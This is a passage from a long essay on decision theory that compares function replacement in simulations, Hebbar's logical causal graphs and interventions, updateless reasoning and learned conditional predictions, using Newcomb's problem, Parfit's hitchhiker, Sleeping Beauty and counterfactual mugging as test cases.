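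At some level she has to compare acts one at a time instead. If she has ten acts, she runs ten simulations, and at least nine of them show her doing something she won't do. The reader concluded that those simulations can't contain an accurate description of her. She could edit the description before giving it to the simulator, or use a simulator that makes the edit itself. The reader thought these two approaches were much the same.

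The general procedure looks like this:

```
CHOOSE(world, f, acts):
    for each act a in acts:
        model  = a copy of world                   # model
        places = LOCATE(f, model)                  # locate instances
        g      = a function that returns a here
                 and otherwise does what f does
        for each place in places:
            put g in that place                    # substitute
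        result = RUN(model)                        # run
        score[a] = UTILITY(result)                 # score
    return the act with the highest score
```

If the world involves chance, the agent runs each edited model many times and averages the scores.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, suppose that LOCATE finds only the instance of *f* in the agent's own head. The simulator replaces that instance but leaves the copy running *f*. The simulator must run CHOOSE to run *f*, which starts another simulation containing another unedited copy, and so on without end. If the agent gives up on simulating the copy and guesses that it cooperates with probability *q*, she calculates the same expected utilities as a follower of CDT, and she defects.

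If LOCATE finds both instances, every run finishes, because the substitute returns its act without simulating anything. Both players cooperate in one run and both defect in the other, so she cooperates.

| Instances edited | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Her own only | 3*q* | 4*q* + 1 |
| Her own and the copy's | 3 | 1 |

The edit therefore both makes the simulation possible and changes its result. It also shows how much depends on LOCATE, which appears as a single step in the pseudocode.

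### How simulations differ from counterfactuals

Even if the agent can find every instance, she needs some reason to trust that the simulation shows what would happen. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) defines conditionals directly in terms of programs. To test "if A, then B", one sets the variables that A mentions, runs the program while ignoring any instruction to change them, and checks whether B holds when the program stops.

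On this definition, if the program never stops, every conditional that begins with A is true. For the prisoner who edits only her own instance, both "if she cooperated, she would get 3" and "if she cooperated, she would get a billion" are true. Vacuists reach the same result for impossible suppositions, but she hasn't supposed anything impossible. Ibeling and Icard also prove that no general method can determine whether an edited program will stop with a given result. A practical simulator therefore needs a time limit or a model simple enough that every run ends.

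They use a story about three neighbours to show a further difference. If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would each want to help, but neither would want to go if the other were already going. When the trouble starts, each looks, sees nobody helping, and sets off without looking again. So if Alf were in trouble, both would go. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were already going, Cam would see her and stay at home.

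Standard logics of counterfactuals don't allow this combination. In those logics, if A would lead to both B and C, then A and B together would lead to C. The rule fails in the story because holding "Bea is going" fixed from the start interrupts the steps that would have led Cam to go. Attaching a time to each fact could restore the rule, but Ibeling and Icard think requiring this is too strict, especially when nobody understands a program's inner workings.

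For the same reason, replacing the agent's function isn't the same as fixing its output. If the simulated world contained her answer before anyone asked her the question, other people might see the answer and react. The pseudocode avoids this by substituting a function that returns its answer at the usual time.

Gan (2025), in *Can simulations aid counterfactual reasoning?*, describes two other differences between counterfactuals and simulations. On the usual understanding of counterfactuals, it is true that if a vehicle had decelerated, snow would have been white. But we wouldn't expect white snow in a simulation of a decelerating vehicle, which need not contain any snow. And if the vehicle really did decelerate, the actual world bears on whether a counterfactual about its decelerating is true, but not on what happens in a simulation.

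Gan concludes that artificial systems can reliably use simulations for counterfactual reasoning only if they have adequate notions of similarity between worlds, relevance between propositions, and compatibility between stipulations. All three matter in Newcomb's problem:

- *Similarity.* Many functions return "both boxes", and the agent has to choose one that is enough like her own.
- *Relevance.* A model that leaves out the predictor will run without any error and favour taking both boxes.
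- *Compatibility.* If the agent stipulates that her function returns "both boxes", that the predictor is never wrong, and that the opaque box is full, no edit can give her a world that fits.

In *Learning the Logic of Simulation* (2025), Gan represents simulated worlds as incomplete sets of sentences that contain only some of their logical consequences. This could stop a contradictory stipulation from implying everything. But Gan thinks the problem of relevance currently limits how well robots that use simulations can handle new situations. An agent who has overlooked a predictor has the same problem.

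The difference about true antecedents also affects the agent. She uses an edited world to evaluate every act, even the one she will actually perform, and in that world a substitute for *f* performs the act. If the world responds differently to the substitute than to *f*, her score for the act can be wrong even though she does the same thing as the substitute.

### Predictors who don't run a copy

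#### Proving theorems about the agent

Suppose the predictor reads the agent's source code and fills the opaque box only if he finds a proof that the code returns "one box". Because he never runs the agent's function, the simulator has no running copy to replace, but it can replace the text he reads.

The one-box substitute is much easier to reason about than *f*. It recognises its input and returns "one box", so the simulated predictor quickly finds a proof. The real predictor has to prove something about *f*, which runs simulations that contain the predictor, and he may run out of time.

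Let *r* be the probability that the predictor would find a proof about the real agent if she did take one box. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 in the simulation but *r* × $1,000,000 in reality. Taking both is worth $1,000, since the predictor can't prove the false claim that she takes one. The choice that is worth more in the simulation, taking one box, is also better in reality if *r* is above 0.1%. Below that, she should take both boxes, but she can't learn this from the simulation.

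In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong points out that a predictor may also forecast an agent's choice by high-level reasoning, without a complete simulation. The predictor might know only that she wants money and thinks carefully. His notes may then contain nothing that the simulator could recognise as an instance of *f*.

#### Approximate simulations

If the predictor runs a simplified model of the agent, LOCATE will miss that model when it searches only for functions provably equivalent to *f*. The agent will then treat the forecast as fixed and take both boxes. If LOCATE accepts near matches, the agent again needs a theory of similarity between algorithms.

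She can sometimes avoid this by making the edit earlier. If the predictor built his model after a long interview with her last week, the simulator can put the substitute in her head before the interview, run the interview, and let the simulated predictor build a new model. If his forecast is right in 80% of the runs, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. She gets the probability that the forecast would match her choice from the simulation, whereas in FDT it would otherwise have to come from a theory of similarity.

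The answer still depends on how the substitute differs from *f*, and reavowed's substitutes differ from it only on the present problem. If the interview covered other subjects, the one-box and both-box substitutes give identical answers, so the predictor makes the same forecast about each. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more. If a substitute were greedier on other problems too, its interview answers would have revealed this.

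But a substitute that differs throughout can distort other parts of the problem. In one of Leong's examples, an agent who takes one box will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and an agent who takes both will later choose between nothing and $10 million. With a perfect predictor and a substitute that otherwise behaves like *f*, taking one box is worth $1,002,000 and taking both is worth $10,001,000. If the substitute also behaved differently elsewhere, it might turn down the $10 million. The agent needs a function that differs from hers enough for the predictor to notice, but not so much that it gets her later choices wrong. Leong proposes that she compare complete policies for all the choices, which handles the later ones but doesn't settle what an interviewer would have noticed.

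### How far back to edit

Leong's account is close to reavowed's, as reavowed acknowledges. Leong complains that CDT changes an agent only at the moment of choice, so someone who defects suddenly cooperates. Leong thinks this is usually a good approximation of a *raw counterfactual*, a consistent model in which she was a different agent beforehand. The approximation fails in Newcomb's problem because the predictor examined her earlier self. Leong therefore suggests finding a function that returns the other act and resembles hers in certain respects, which the essay doesn't specify. That function would then replace hers in every process that depends on hers.

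#### Forgetting what one has seen

Sometimes an agent knows so much that at most one raw counterfactual is consistent. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, only someone who will leave the $1,000 can see two full boxes. Leong's solution is *erasure*, in which the agent ignores what she sees and anything else that reveals her choice. This leaves two consistent possibilities: agents who leave the $1,000 get $1 million, and agents who take both boxes find one empty and get $1,000. Leong therefore recommends leaving the $1,000.

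reavowed doesn't think the agent should have to forget that she has seen a full box, as long as she considers that she may be inside the predictor's simulation. A rough calculation shows how this could work. Let *s* be the probability that she is simulated, and suppose she cares about what the real agent wins. Leaving the $1,000 is worth $1,000,000 either way. Taking both gives the real agent $1,000 if she is simulated and $1,001,000 if she isn't, so it is worth $1,001,000 − *s* × $1,000,000. She should leave the $1,000 if *s* is above 0.1%.

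The advice therefore depends on how the predictor works, as reavowed accepts. If the predictor uses the high-level reasoning Leong describes instead of a simulation, *s* is zero and the agent takes both boxes. Under Leong's erasure, the advice is the same for both predictors.

In the comments under Leong's essay, a reader objected that erasure leaves too many choices open to simplify the problem much. Leong admitted there was no general rule for what to erase, but thought it would be easier to explain why we should care about consistent situations than inconsistent ones.

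The reader also described a dinner in which a perfect predictor cooks the agent a meal that he expects her to eat. If he serves something she dislikes, she can infer that she will eat it. Yet she should be disposed to refuse such meals, because then he will never serve them. Function replacement gives this advice if the simulation begins before he chooses the meal. If it begins after he serves it, refusing only leaves her hungry. So the agent has to choose a starting time as well as a function. The starting time determines whether she holds her observations fixed, and critics and defenders of FDT disagree about whether to do so in Bomb.

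#### Policy-dependent source code

Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, has proposed two other ways to do without logical counterfactuals. She imagines a robot that reads its own source code, A, and then performs act X. It later considers what would have happened if it had performed Y. Since A returns X, the question seems to require an impossible world.

One of her alternatives is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the robot is still deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what follows from each act. Once it knows, every conditional about the acts it didn't perform is trivially true. Another agent with more computing power may know what the robot will do before the robot does, so the two can't easily agree about whether the robot chose well. The robot may also find a spurious proof while deciding.

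Taylor came to prefer *policy-dependent source code*. The same code can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had performed Y, its code would have been something else, such as B, and it would have read B. This makes the supposition consistent, but what the robot saw earlier now depends on what it does later, and its programmers must have written B. Taylor expects this chain of differences to end in different random events, initial conditions or even laws of physics.

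One reader worried that the most plausible world in which the code is B might be very unlike ours. Suppose a robot has learned from many trials that the left path pays $10 and the right path $5. To evaluate going right, it imagines having code that would go right even after those trials. Such code might be more common in worlds where the right path pays more. If, to use invented numbers, the right path pays $100 in a tenth of the worlds with such code and $5 in the rest, going right is worth $14.50 on average. The robot therefore goes right and gets $5.

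Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximises its reward and still goes right. But she agreed that the idea was not yet a worked-out theory, and expected it to have a lot in common with EDT. The robot's mistake is much like refraining from smoking because smokers tend to have the lesion.

Another reader suggested the smallest possible change, in which B is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea, and it is very close to reavowed's substitute. This change lets the robot keep everything it has learned about the two paths, but it doesn't explain why anyone would have written such a program.

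#### An agent who notices the edit

A small edit can leave evidence of the original function. Suppose that the simulator puts the both-box substitute in the agent's head but leaves a printout of *f* on her desk. After taking both boxes, the simulated agent reads the printout and sees that *f* would have taken one. If she then spends a week investigating, the simulation will count that lost week against taking both boxes, although the real agent would never lose it.

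reavowed's rule would replace the printout too, since the edit covers the agent's description of herself and every other instance of *f* in the model. Even if the simulator misses one, the simulated agent hasn't found a contradiction. One reader of Taylor's proposal argued that a simulation can begin from any state one likes. If an agent inside it works out that an ideal agent would have acted differently, she can infer only that she isn't that ideal agent. The danger is that her discovery changes what she does next.

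*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes a more drastic way to deal with discoveries, though for another purpose. Its author wants future simulators to test how powerful beings treat weaker ones. The simulators would edit the beings' minds and observations so that false mathematics seemed correct to them. Whenever a being noticed an inconsistency, the simulators would rewind its thoughts and edit them again. The author accepts that a simulator can't make 2 + 2 equal 5 and can only make someone believe that it does.

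Rewinding would be a poor addition to CHOOSE, because the agent wants to know what would happen to someone who differs from her only in one choice, and each further edit makes the simulated agent less like her.

### Whether the problem has only moved

A reader of reavowed's post argued that the phrase "replace all instances" contains the whole problem of logical counterfactuals. The agent's program may occur in the world in a rewritten but equivalent form, and one has to say what replacing it there would mean. Let A be the agent's program and B the program for the world. The reader claimed that two statements are equivalent:

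- "A returns *x*" provably implies "B returns *y*".
- Some program C is provably equivalent to B, and C would return *y* if one put *x* in place of every exact instance of A inside it.

If so, editing programs is just another way of reasoning from the false statement that A returned *x*.

reavowed answered that the second statement allows too much rewriting. Suppose that A in fact returns 1, for "one box", and that B returns the agent's winnings of $1,000,000. The following steps make taking both boxes worth any amount at all:

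1. Write a version of B in which a differently worded program that also returns 1 stands wherever A stood. Call it B*.
2. Let C be the program that calculates B* + *k* × (A − 1), for some number *k*.
3. Since A returns 1, the second part is zero, so C is provably equivalent to B.
4. Now put 2, for "both boxes", in place of A. B* doesn't contain A, so it still returns $1,000,000, and C returns $1,000,000 + *k*.

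With *k* = $999,000,000, taking both boxes seems to be worth a billion dollars. This is explosion again, this time caused by editing a program. To prevent it, reavowed proposed a stricter rule that allows replacing subprograms of B that are provably equivalent to A, but forbids rewriting the rest of B first. If B contains nothing equivalent to A, the edit leaves B unchanged.

The stricter rule blocks this trick but still needs a careful definition of equivalence. If A takes no input and returns 1, it is equivalent to any line of B that returns 1, such as one that calculates a price by subtracting 2 from 3. Replacing that line would wrongly change the price. The agent can avoid most accidental matches by comparing functions over many inputs, and a relabelling map could find instances that use another notation. But no program can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent,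 so LOCATE will sometimes miss an instance.

The reader then asked what a subprogram would be in a world made of cells. In the Game of Life, each cell in a grid is on or off, and its next state depends on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. People have built computers out of patterns in this grid. If one of these computers runs the agent's function, LOCATE has to find that function in what looks like a long list of cell states. It must recognise some moving patterns as signals, determine which signals stand for which digits, and read the digits as a program.

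Once it has done so, the edit raises no logical difficulty. The simulator changes the starting cells to make the buried computer store the substitute, then runs the grid by its usual rules, so every step of the run is possible.

reavowed called the task of finding instances "a deep and interesting one" and didn't claim to have solved it, but denied that function replacement had introduced it. An FDT agent who sets her function's output also has to know whether something in the grid computes that function. This is a fair reply to the charge that function replacement is worse than FDT. Both need a list of instances, but the FDT agent must also suppose something false about her function, and the agent who replaces it doesn't.

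The advantage is smaller when FDT comes with a graph. Setting a node on a graph doesn't lead to explosion either, and someone who knows where the instances are can draw the arrows. The simulator adds a way to work out some of those arrows. If the model includes the interview and the predictor's methods, the agent can edit herself in the model before the interview and see how the forecast changes, without first deciding whether the predictor's notes resemble her.

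This doesn't help with the twin who evolved independently on the other side of the universe, because no edit to the agent, however early, can affect the twin.

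## Logical causal graphs and interventions on them

If a graph has a node for the function that an agent and its twin both compute, setting that node can affect the twin, even one who evolved independently on the other side of the universe. Editing a simulated world can't do this. Such a graph treats mathematical facts somewhat like physical events, in that some depend on others. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given, but other work tries to explain where it comes from and what an intervention on it does.

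### Two early attempts

Soares and Fallenstein tried to formalise updateless decision theory in two ways, one using a graph and the other using proof search. Like FDT, the theory evaluates an act by supposing that the agent's algorithm returns it.

#### Using a graph

The graph-based rule is almost the same as FDT's formula, so it needs a method for building the graph. A detailed description of the world would mention transistors or neurons instead of algorithms, so the agent has to simplify it until her algorithm is a single node. She also has to recognize processes that depend on that algorithm without being exact copies of it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the right graph, the agent's algorithm and a random source both have arrows to the opponent's act. With the payoffs used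 earlier, she should cooperate, since 80% is above the threshold of 5/7. If she searched only for exact copies, she would leave out the arrow from her algorithm and defect.

The rule also needs a way to carry a change in the agent's algorithm over to other algorithms that correlate with it but don't refer to it. This is the problem of similar algorithms again.

#### Using proof search

The other attempt does without a graph. The environment is itself an algorithm, which contains the agent and computes what it gets. The agent can therefore look for proofs about the whole environment, using Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers:

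1. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, it looks for an act with a proof of the statement "if my algorithm returns this act, the environment returns this outcome".
3. If it finds one, it performs that act. Otherwise, it moves on to the next outcome.
4. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it performs the first act on its list.

In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the possible payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent finds no proof that either act yields 5, since it could get 5 only by defecting while its copy cooperated. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 3, so it cooperates. The agent does not need to be told where its copy is, because a proof about the environment has to cover every instance of the algorithm, even disguised ones.

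To know that no proof exists, the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will stop. Soares and Fallenstein consider this forgivable, because they want to define a good choice, not write a practical program. A more serious limitation is that there may be no proof to find if the environment involves chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

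The agent can also do badly when it does find proofs. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he expects it to adapt to whatever he writes, and he writes 9. Because the agent predicts this, it writes 1 and gets $1, while the human gets $9.

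The principle of explosion causes another failure. Suppose someone uses the method to find the best act for a program that always returns "Low", where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return "Med", so it also proves that if the program returned "Med", the program would get 3. If the search tries Med before High, it wrongly identifies Med as the best act.

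Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that an agent avoids this failure when it uses the method to choose its own act. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that arithmetic proves that the agent won't perform some act.
2. Arithmetic then also proves that this act would lead to the best outcome, since anything follows from a falsehood.
3. The search begins with the best outcome, so the agent performs either this act or another one that provably leads to the best outcome.
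4. It can't perform this act, or arithmetic would have proved something false.
5. So the agent gets the best outcome. If it doesn't, there was no act that arithmetic could rule out, and every proof it found was genuine.

This agent solves the five-and-ten problem. It first looks for a proof that some act yields $10, finds one for taking the $10 bill, and takes it. The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's example accepts any proof that taking the $5 bill yields more, so a spurious proof can mislead it.

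Soares and Fallenstein still found the method's mistake about the "Low" program troubling. They also doubted that the method could be extended to environments that involve chance, where the agent would again have to condition on statements with probability zero.

### What an intervention has to forget

Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (LessWrong, March 2026) returns to the graph-based approach and begins by defining a *logical do-operator*, an intervention on a logical fact.

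In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of the agent's act is in her future. She can't have observed any of it, so it makes no difference whether an intervention keeps or discards her downstream observations. In a logical causal graph, it can make a difference, because she may already have observed something downstream. For example, the hitchhiker who has reached town intervenes on the node "does my algorithm pay?". The driver's decision depends on that node, so "I am in town" lies downstream of it, but she can already see that she is in town.

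If she keeps this observation, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses. If she forgets it, she again treats the driver's decision as undetermined and pays, as in FDT's earlier calculation. For her to pay without having committed herself in advance, she must therefore forget downstream facts when she intervenes.

The agent must also decide whether to cut the arrows that lead into the node. If she cuts them, she learns nothing about upstream facts from supposing that she performs an act. If she leaves them, she treats the act as evidence about those facts. This gives four possible operators, each of which ends by conditioning on the act:

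| | Keep downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Option 1: hitchhiker refuses | Option 2: hitchhiker pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | Option 3 (EDT): hitchhiker refuses | Option 4: hitchhiker pays |

Option 3 is EDT, because the agent only conditions on the act. Hebbar is unsure whether option 2 or option 4 is better. Option 4 seems more likely to support evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should cooperate with distant strangers who reason as she does, because her cooperation is evidence of theirs. The two options also differ on a form of blackmail discussed below.

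The table separates two questions that people often conflate when arguing about FDT. In MacAskill's Bomb, if the predictor's simulation saw a bomb, the real bomb is downstream of the agent's response to seeing one. Under options 2 and 4, the agent therefore disregards the bomb and takes Left. Someone who finds this absurd could choose option 1, which still cuts incoming arrows, but then Parfit's hitchhiker would refuse to pay.

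### Where the arrows come from

Hebbar thinks that some logical facts cause others, and that this causation has a direction. In Newcomb's problem, the fact that the agent's algorithm takes one box causes the fact that the predictor fills the opaque box, not the other way round. In an example from arithmetic, a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 differ by 2 in exactly two cases: 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. Individual facts such as 27 − 25 = 2 seem to explain why there are two cases, but the number of cases doesn't explain them.

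Hebbar makes this precise using conditional independence, which also helps researchers infer ordinary causal graphs from data. Two facts are independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. In the calculator example, someone who hasn't worked out 6288 + 1048 can learn a lot about the Tokyo display by looking at the one in Paris. Once she knows that the sum is 7336, she learns nothing more about the Tokyo display from the Paris one. The displays are therefore dependent, but independent given the sum. This pattern fits a graph with arrows from the sum to both displays.

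The test works only while the agent is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives a probability of 0.6 to her algorithm taking one box, 0.6 to the opaque box being full, and 0.59 to both. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they are dependent. Once she has proved both, each has probability 1, and the probability of both is also 1. Since 1 × 1 = 1, the test no longer detects the dependence. Hebbar considers three ways around this.

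#### A rewound world model

An agent with limited time must choose before she has worked out every relevant logical fact, so she needs a model that assigns probabilities to such facts. If she already knows one of them, she could rewind the model to a state before she knew it, or erase the arguments that led her to it.

The agent has to forget that her algorithm takes one box while remembering that the prediction depends on the algorithm. Hebbar has no specific method for doing this, and an otherwise reasonable world model might not allow it. If she learned both facts from a single argument, it isn't obvious which parts to erase. Leong's proposal that an agent should ignore whatever reveals her choice has a similar gap.

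#### An earlier step of a logical inductor

A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it does more computation. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues introduced the idea in 2016, treating each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

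The numbered steps give "rewinding" a definite meaning, because the agent can use the probabilities from a step at which the facts were still uncertain, but she still has to choose the step. The condition about traders constrains the prices only in the long run, so the probabilities at an early step may be poor, and at a late step the facts may no longer be uncertain. If the pattern of dependence differs between steps, the steps will support different graphs.

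#### Shared information between arguments

The third approach, which doesn't require the agent to be ignorant, borrows from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. That theory measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Two strings share information if one program that prints both can be shorter than two separate programs combined. Similarly, two mathematical facts are dependent if their shortest proofs have parts in common. If one fact takes 100 lines to prove, another takes 120, and both together take 150, the proofs share 70 lines.

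People are often confident of mathematical claims they can't prove, so Hebbar would replace proofs with heuristic arguments, which make a claim likely without proving it. This requires a way to measure the length of a heuristic argument, which Hebbar doesn't provide. Hebbar also wants to check that the resulting graphs match intuitions about which facts cause which.

A reader pointed out that the measure seems to detect only positive dependence. A proof of one fact can't make another fact harder to prove, because one can always write the two proofs one after the other. But learning that one statement is true can make another less likely, and shared proof length can't show this. The measure is also symmetric in the two facts, so the direction of dependence has to come from patterns among three or more facts.

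### When several graphs fit

Even an agent who knows exactly which facts are independent may not know which way an arrow points. The probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.59 fit an arrow from her algorithm's output to the contents of the box and an arrow in the opposite direction equally well. The two graphs lead to different advice. If the arrow runs from the contents to the output, an agent who uses option 2 cuts it. She then gives the box a 0.6 chance of being full whatever she does, and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

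Hebbar replies that conditional independence is the only part of causation that matters here. This is hard to reconcile with the logical do-operator, because the two graphs imply the same independences but lead to different recommended acts.

Hebbar also replies that real causal graphs are very rich, so if one fact doesn't cause another, some further relation will probably show it. Suppose the agent has established that how much her algorithm values money affects whether it takes one box. If the contents of the box also affected her choice, and had no other connection with how much she values money, the contents would be independent of how much she values money. If the two are correlated, the arrow must run from her choice to the box.

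This method fails if the agent is certain that the predictor is perfect. The box is then full exactly when her algorithm takes one box, so the two facts have the same relations to everything else, and she can't use any further fact to tell which is upstream. To use the method, she would have to reason from an earlier state in which she wasn't yet sure that the predictor was perfect.

### The full procedure

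Hebbar combines these ideas into a procedure, using option 2 by default:

1. *Guess (left to intuition).* The agent writes down an intuitive guess at the causal structure that connects the relevant logical facts.
2. *Test.* She checks whether the facts have the conditional independences that her graph implies. If her probabilities are far from 0 and 1, she uses them as they are. If some are close to 0 or 1, she rewinds her model or compares heuristic arguments.
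3. *Revise.* She changes the graph until it passes the test.
4. *Intervene.* For each act, she forgets all observations of downstream facts, cuts the arrows into the node for her choice, and conditions on the act. Under option 4, she leaves the arrows in place.
5. *Don't update.* She never revises her probabilities in response to observations, and adjusts her bets instead.

Hebbar says a proper formalisation would eliminate step 1. The test can reject a bad guess, but if several graphs pass, the agent's choice may depend on which one she tried first.

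### Double counting

The fifth step addresses a problem that arises in Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. She can't tell the wakings apart. According to the self-indication assumption, she should weight each result by the number of wakings it produces, so when she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3.

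Suppose that at each waking she can take a bet that wins *W* dollars if the coin landed tails and loses *L* dollars if it landed heads. Under FDT, her function returns the same answer at every waking, so if she bets and the coin landed tails, she wins twice.

- Expected gain, using her updated probabilities: 2/3 × 2*W* − 1/3 × *L* = (4*W* − *L*) / 3
- Average gain per experiment: 1/2 × 2*W* − 1/2 × *L* = (2*W* − *L*) / 2

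She accepts the bet on tails whenever *L* is less than 4*W*, but it loses money on average whenever *L* is more than 2*W*. If *W* is $1 and *L* is $3, she expects to gain about 33 cents but loses an average of 50 cents per experiment. She has counted the extra waking twice, once in the probability of tails and once in her winnings. An EDT agent makes the same mistake. A CDT agent counts only the winnings from her present waking, so her expected gain is 2/3 × *W* − 1/3 × *L*, and she correctly accepts only when *L* is less than 2*W*.

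Hebbar sees no elegant solution and adopts a fix from EDT, in which the agent keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 when she wakes. The two winning bets then give the correct odds of 2:1.

The same problem can arise with ordinary evidence. Suppose that 100 copies of an agent care about their total winnings, and each uses a separate calculator to check whether a difficult mathematical statement is true. They begin 50% confident that it is, and each calculator has a 1% chance of giving the wrong answer. A copy who sees "true" would normally become 99% confident. But every copy who sees "true" makes the same bet, and there are about 99 of them if the statement is true and about one if it is false. If she updates and also counts the copies, she bets at odds of up to 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1. If she stays at 50% and counts the copies, she bets at the correct odds of 99 to 1, as if she had updated.

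The drawback of the patch is that the agent never updates her initial beliefs about the world. She can still change her mind in response to logical arguments, so she has to distinguish between working something out in her head and reading the answer from a calculator. Hebbar calls this distinction "arbitrary and ugly" but doesn't know of a better patch. One reader was less troubled, arguing that probability is only a rough abstraction and that an agent can easily avoid the problem by not updating.

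The patch also makes the forgetting in step 4 less important. A hitchhiker who never updates on seeing the town has nothing to forget unless she has deduced, by logic alone, that the driver would rescue her.

#### Why not return to CDT?

CDT avoids double counting, but Hebbar rejects it because of its advice in cases like the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In another, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button. Each press costs the agent $1, and she gets $1,000 if at least two copies press. Since all three do the same thing, pressing yields $997 and not pressing yields nothing. But a CDT agent treats the other two copies' acts as fixed. Whether both press or neither does, her own press costs her $1 and gains her nothing, so she doesn't press.

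In a variant, pressing is free, but the agent loses $1 if exactly one copy presses. This outcome is impossible, yet a CDT agent who expects the other copies not to press will avoid the button. Hebbar admits that FDT also considers impossible situations, but thinks it does so in a more reasonable way. A reader suggested that CDT could endorse the best policy if the agent could randomise, but Hebbar's example rules out randomising.

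### Blackmail by proof

A logical version of XOR blackmail shows the effect of cutting the incoming arrows. In the ordinary version, the letter about termites is downstream of the agent's choice. Under options 2 and 4, she therefore forgets the letter, compares the average losses of the two policies and refuses to pay.

In Hebbar's logical version, the agent has a proof instead of a letter she could forget. She found the proof early in her life, before she had heard of updateless reasoning, and it shows that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money isn't logically upstream of her death. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

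- Under option 4, she treats burning the money as evidence that she will live. Burning it is worth −$10 and keeping it is worth −$1,000,000, so she burns it.
- Under option 2, she cuts the arrows into her choice. Her chance of dying is then the same whatever she does, so she keeps the $10.

These verdicts assume that burning and dying are connected through facts upstream of both. The agent might instead draw a separate node for the statement she proved. That node would be downstream of her choice, because whether she burns the money helps determine whether the statement is true. She would then forget the statement under either option and keep her $10. The verdict of option 4 therefore depends on her initial guess about the graph.

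Hebbar doesn't settle what she should do. Someone with evidential intuitions might burn the money, while someone else might refuse because burning it doesn't cause her to live, or because she would have wanted to commit to refusing before she found the proof. It is also doubtful whether the case is possible. An agent who never updates on observations can't learn the statement from a trustworthy predictor, and it is hard to see how she could deduce it unless burning the money did affect whether she died. Hebbar allows that a theory should perhaps give the right answer even in impossible cases.

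Hebbar uses such cases to find a theory that gives the right answer "for the right reason". A reader saw a tension in this method because it involves judging theories by whether their verdicts seem right. The reader thought it would be better to ask directly what it means for a decision to have good consequences.

### A mathematical coin

The earlier coin bet, in which a predictor pays the agent's winnings only if she would have paid after losing, is a form of *counterfactual mugging*. In the logical version, a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Suppose a perfect predictor chooses a distant digit of π that the agent hasn't calculated. If the digit is even, he asks her for $100. If it is odd, he gives her $10,000, provided she would have paid had it been even.

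While she is unsure about the digit, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. She then works out in her head that the digit is even, and the predictor asks her for $100.

Under Hebbar's procedure, she refuses. The digit isn't downstream of her choice, so intervening on the choice doesn't make her forget it. Given that the digit is even, paying costs her $100 and refusing costs nothing. She would pay only if she chose using the beliefs she held before doing the calculation, which means being updateless about logic as well as about observations. Hebbar accepts that this updatelessness has to be added separately, as it does for EDT and CDT.

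With a physical coin, she pays because she never updates on how it landed. She also pays if she reads the digit from a calculator, since the display is an observation. Whether she pays therefore depends on whether she or the calculator computes the digit, although the digit is even in both cases.

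## Replacing logical counterfactuals with learned predictions

An agent might avoid logical counterfactuals by predicting what will happen given that she performs a particular act. She can improve her predictions with experience, and she never has to suppose that a function returned something it doesn't return. But EDT also evaluates acts this way, so the approach may bring back EDT's verdicts.

### Demski's case for conditional expectations

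Abram Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) compares two estimates of an act's value. The conditional expectation is the utility an agent should expect on learning that she performs the act. The counterfactual expectation is the utility she thinks she would get if she performed it. Demski argues that the two should be equal, which means that EDT has the right counterfactuals.

His reason is that he can construct a *Dutch book* against any agent whose estimates differ. This is a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The essay doesn't derive this result, but an example with invented stakes shows how such bets could work. Suppose a follower of CDT faces Newcomb's problem and is 50% confident that she will take both boxes, so she gives the opaque box a 50% chance of being full.

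1. Before she chooses, a bookmaker pays her 2 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the opaque box is full. They agree to cancel the sale if she takes only one box. If she takes both, the box has a 1% chance of being full, so the ticket should cost her only 1 cent on average.
2. When she chooses, the bookmaker offers to sell her an identical ticket for 40 cents if she takes both boxes. By her causal reasoning, taking both leaves the chance at 50%, so she values the ticket at 50 cents and accepts.
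3. The two tickets cancel out. She is 38 cents poorer if she takes both boxes and no poorer if she takes one.
4. The bookmaker also offers her an even bet of 19 cents that she will take both boxes, which she considers fair. She now loses 19 cents whatever she does.

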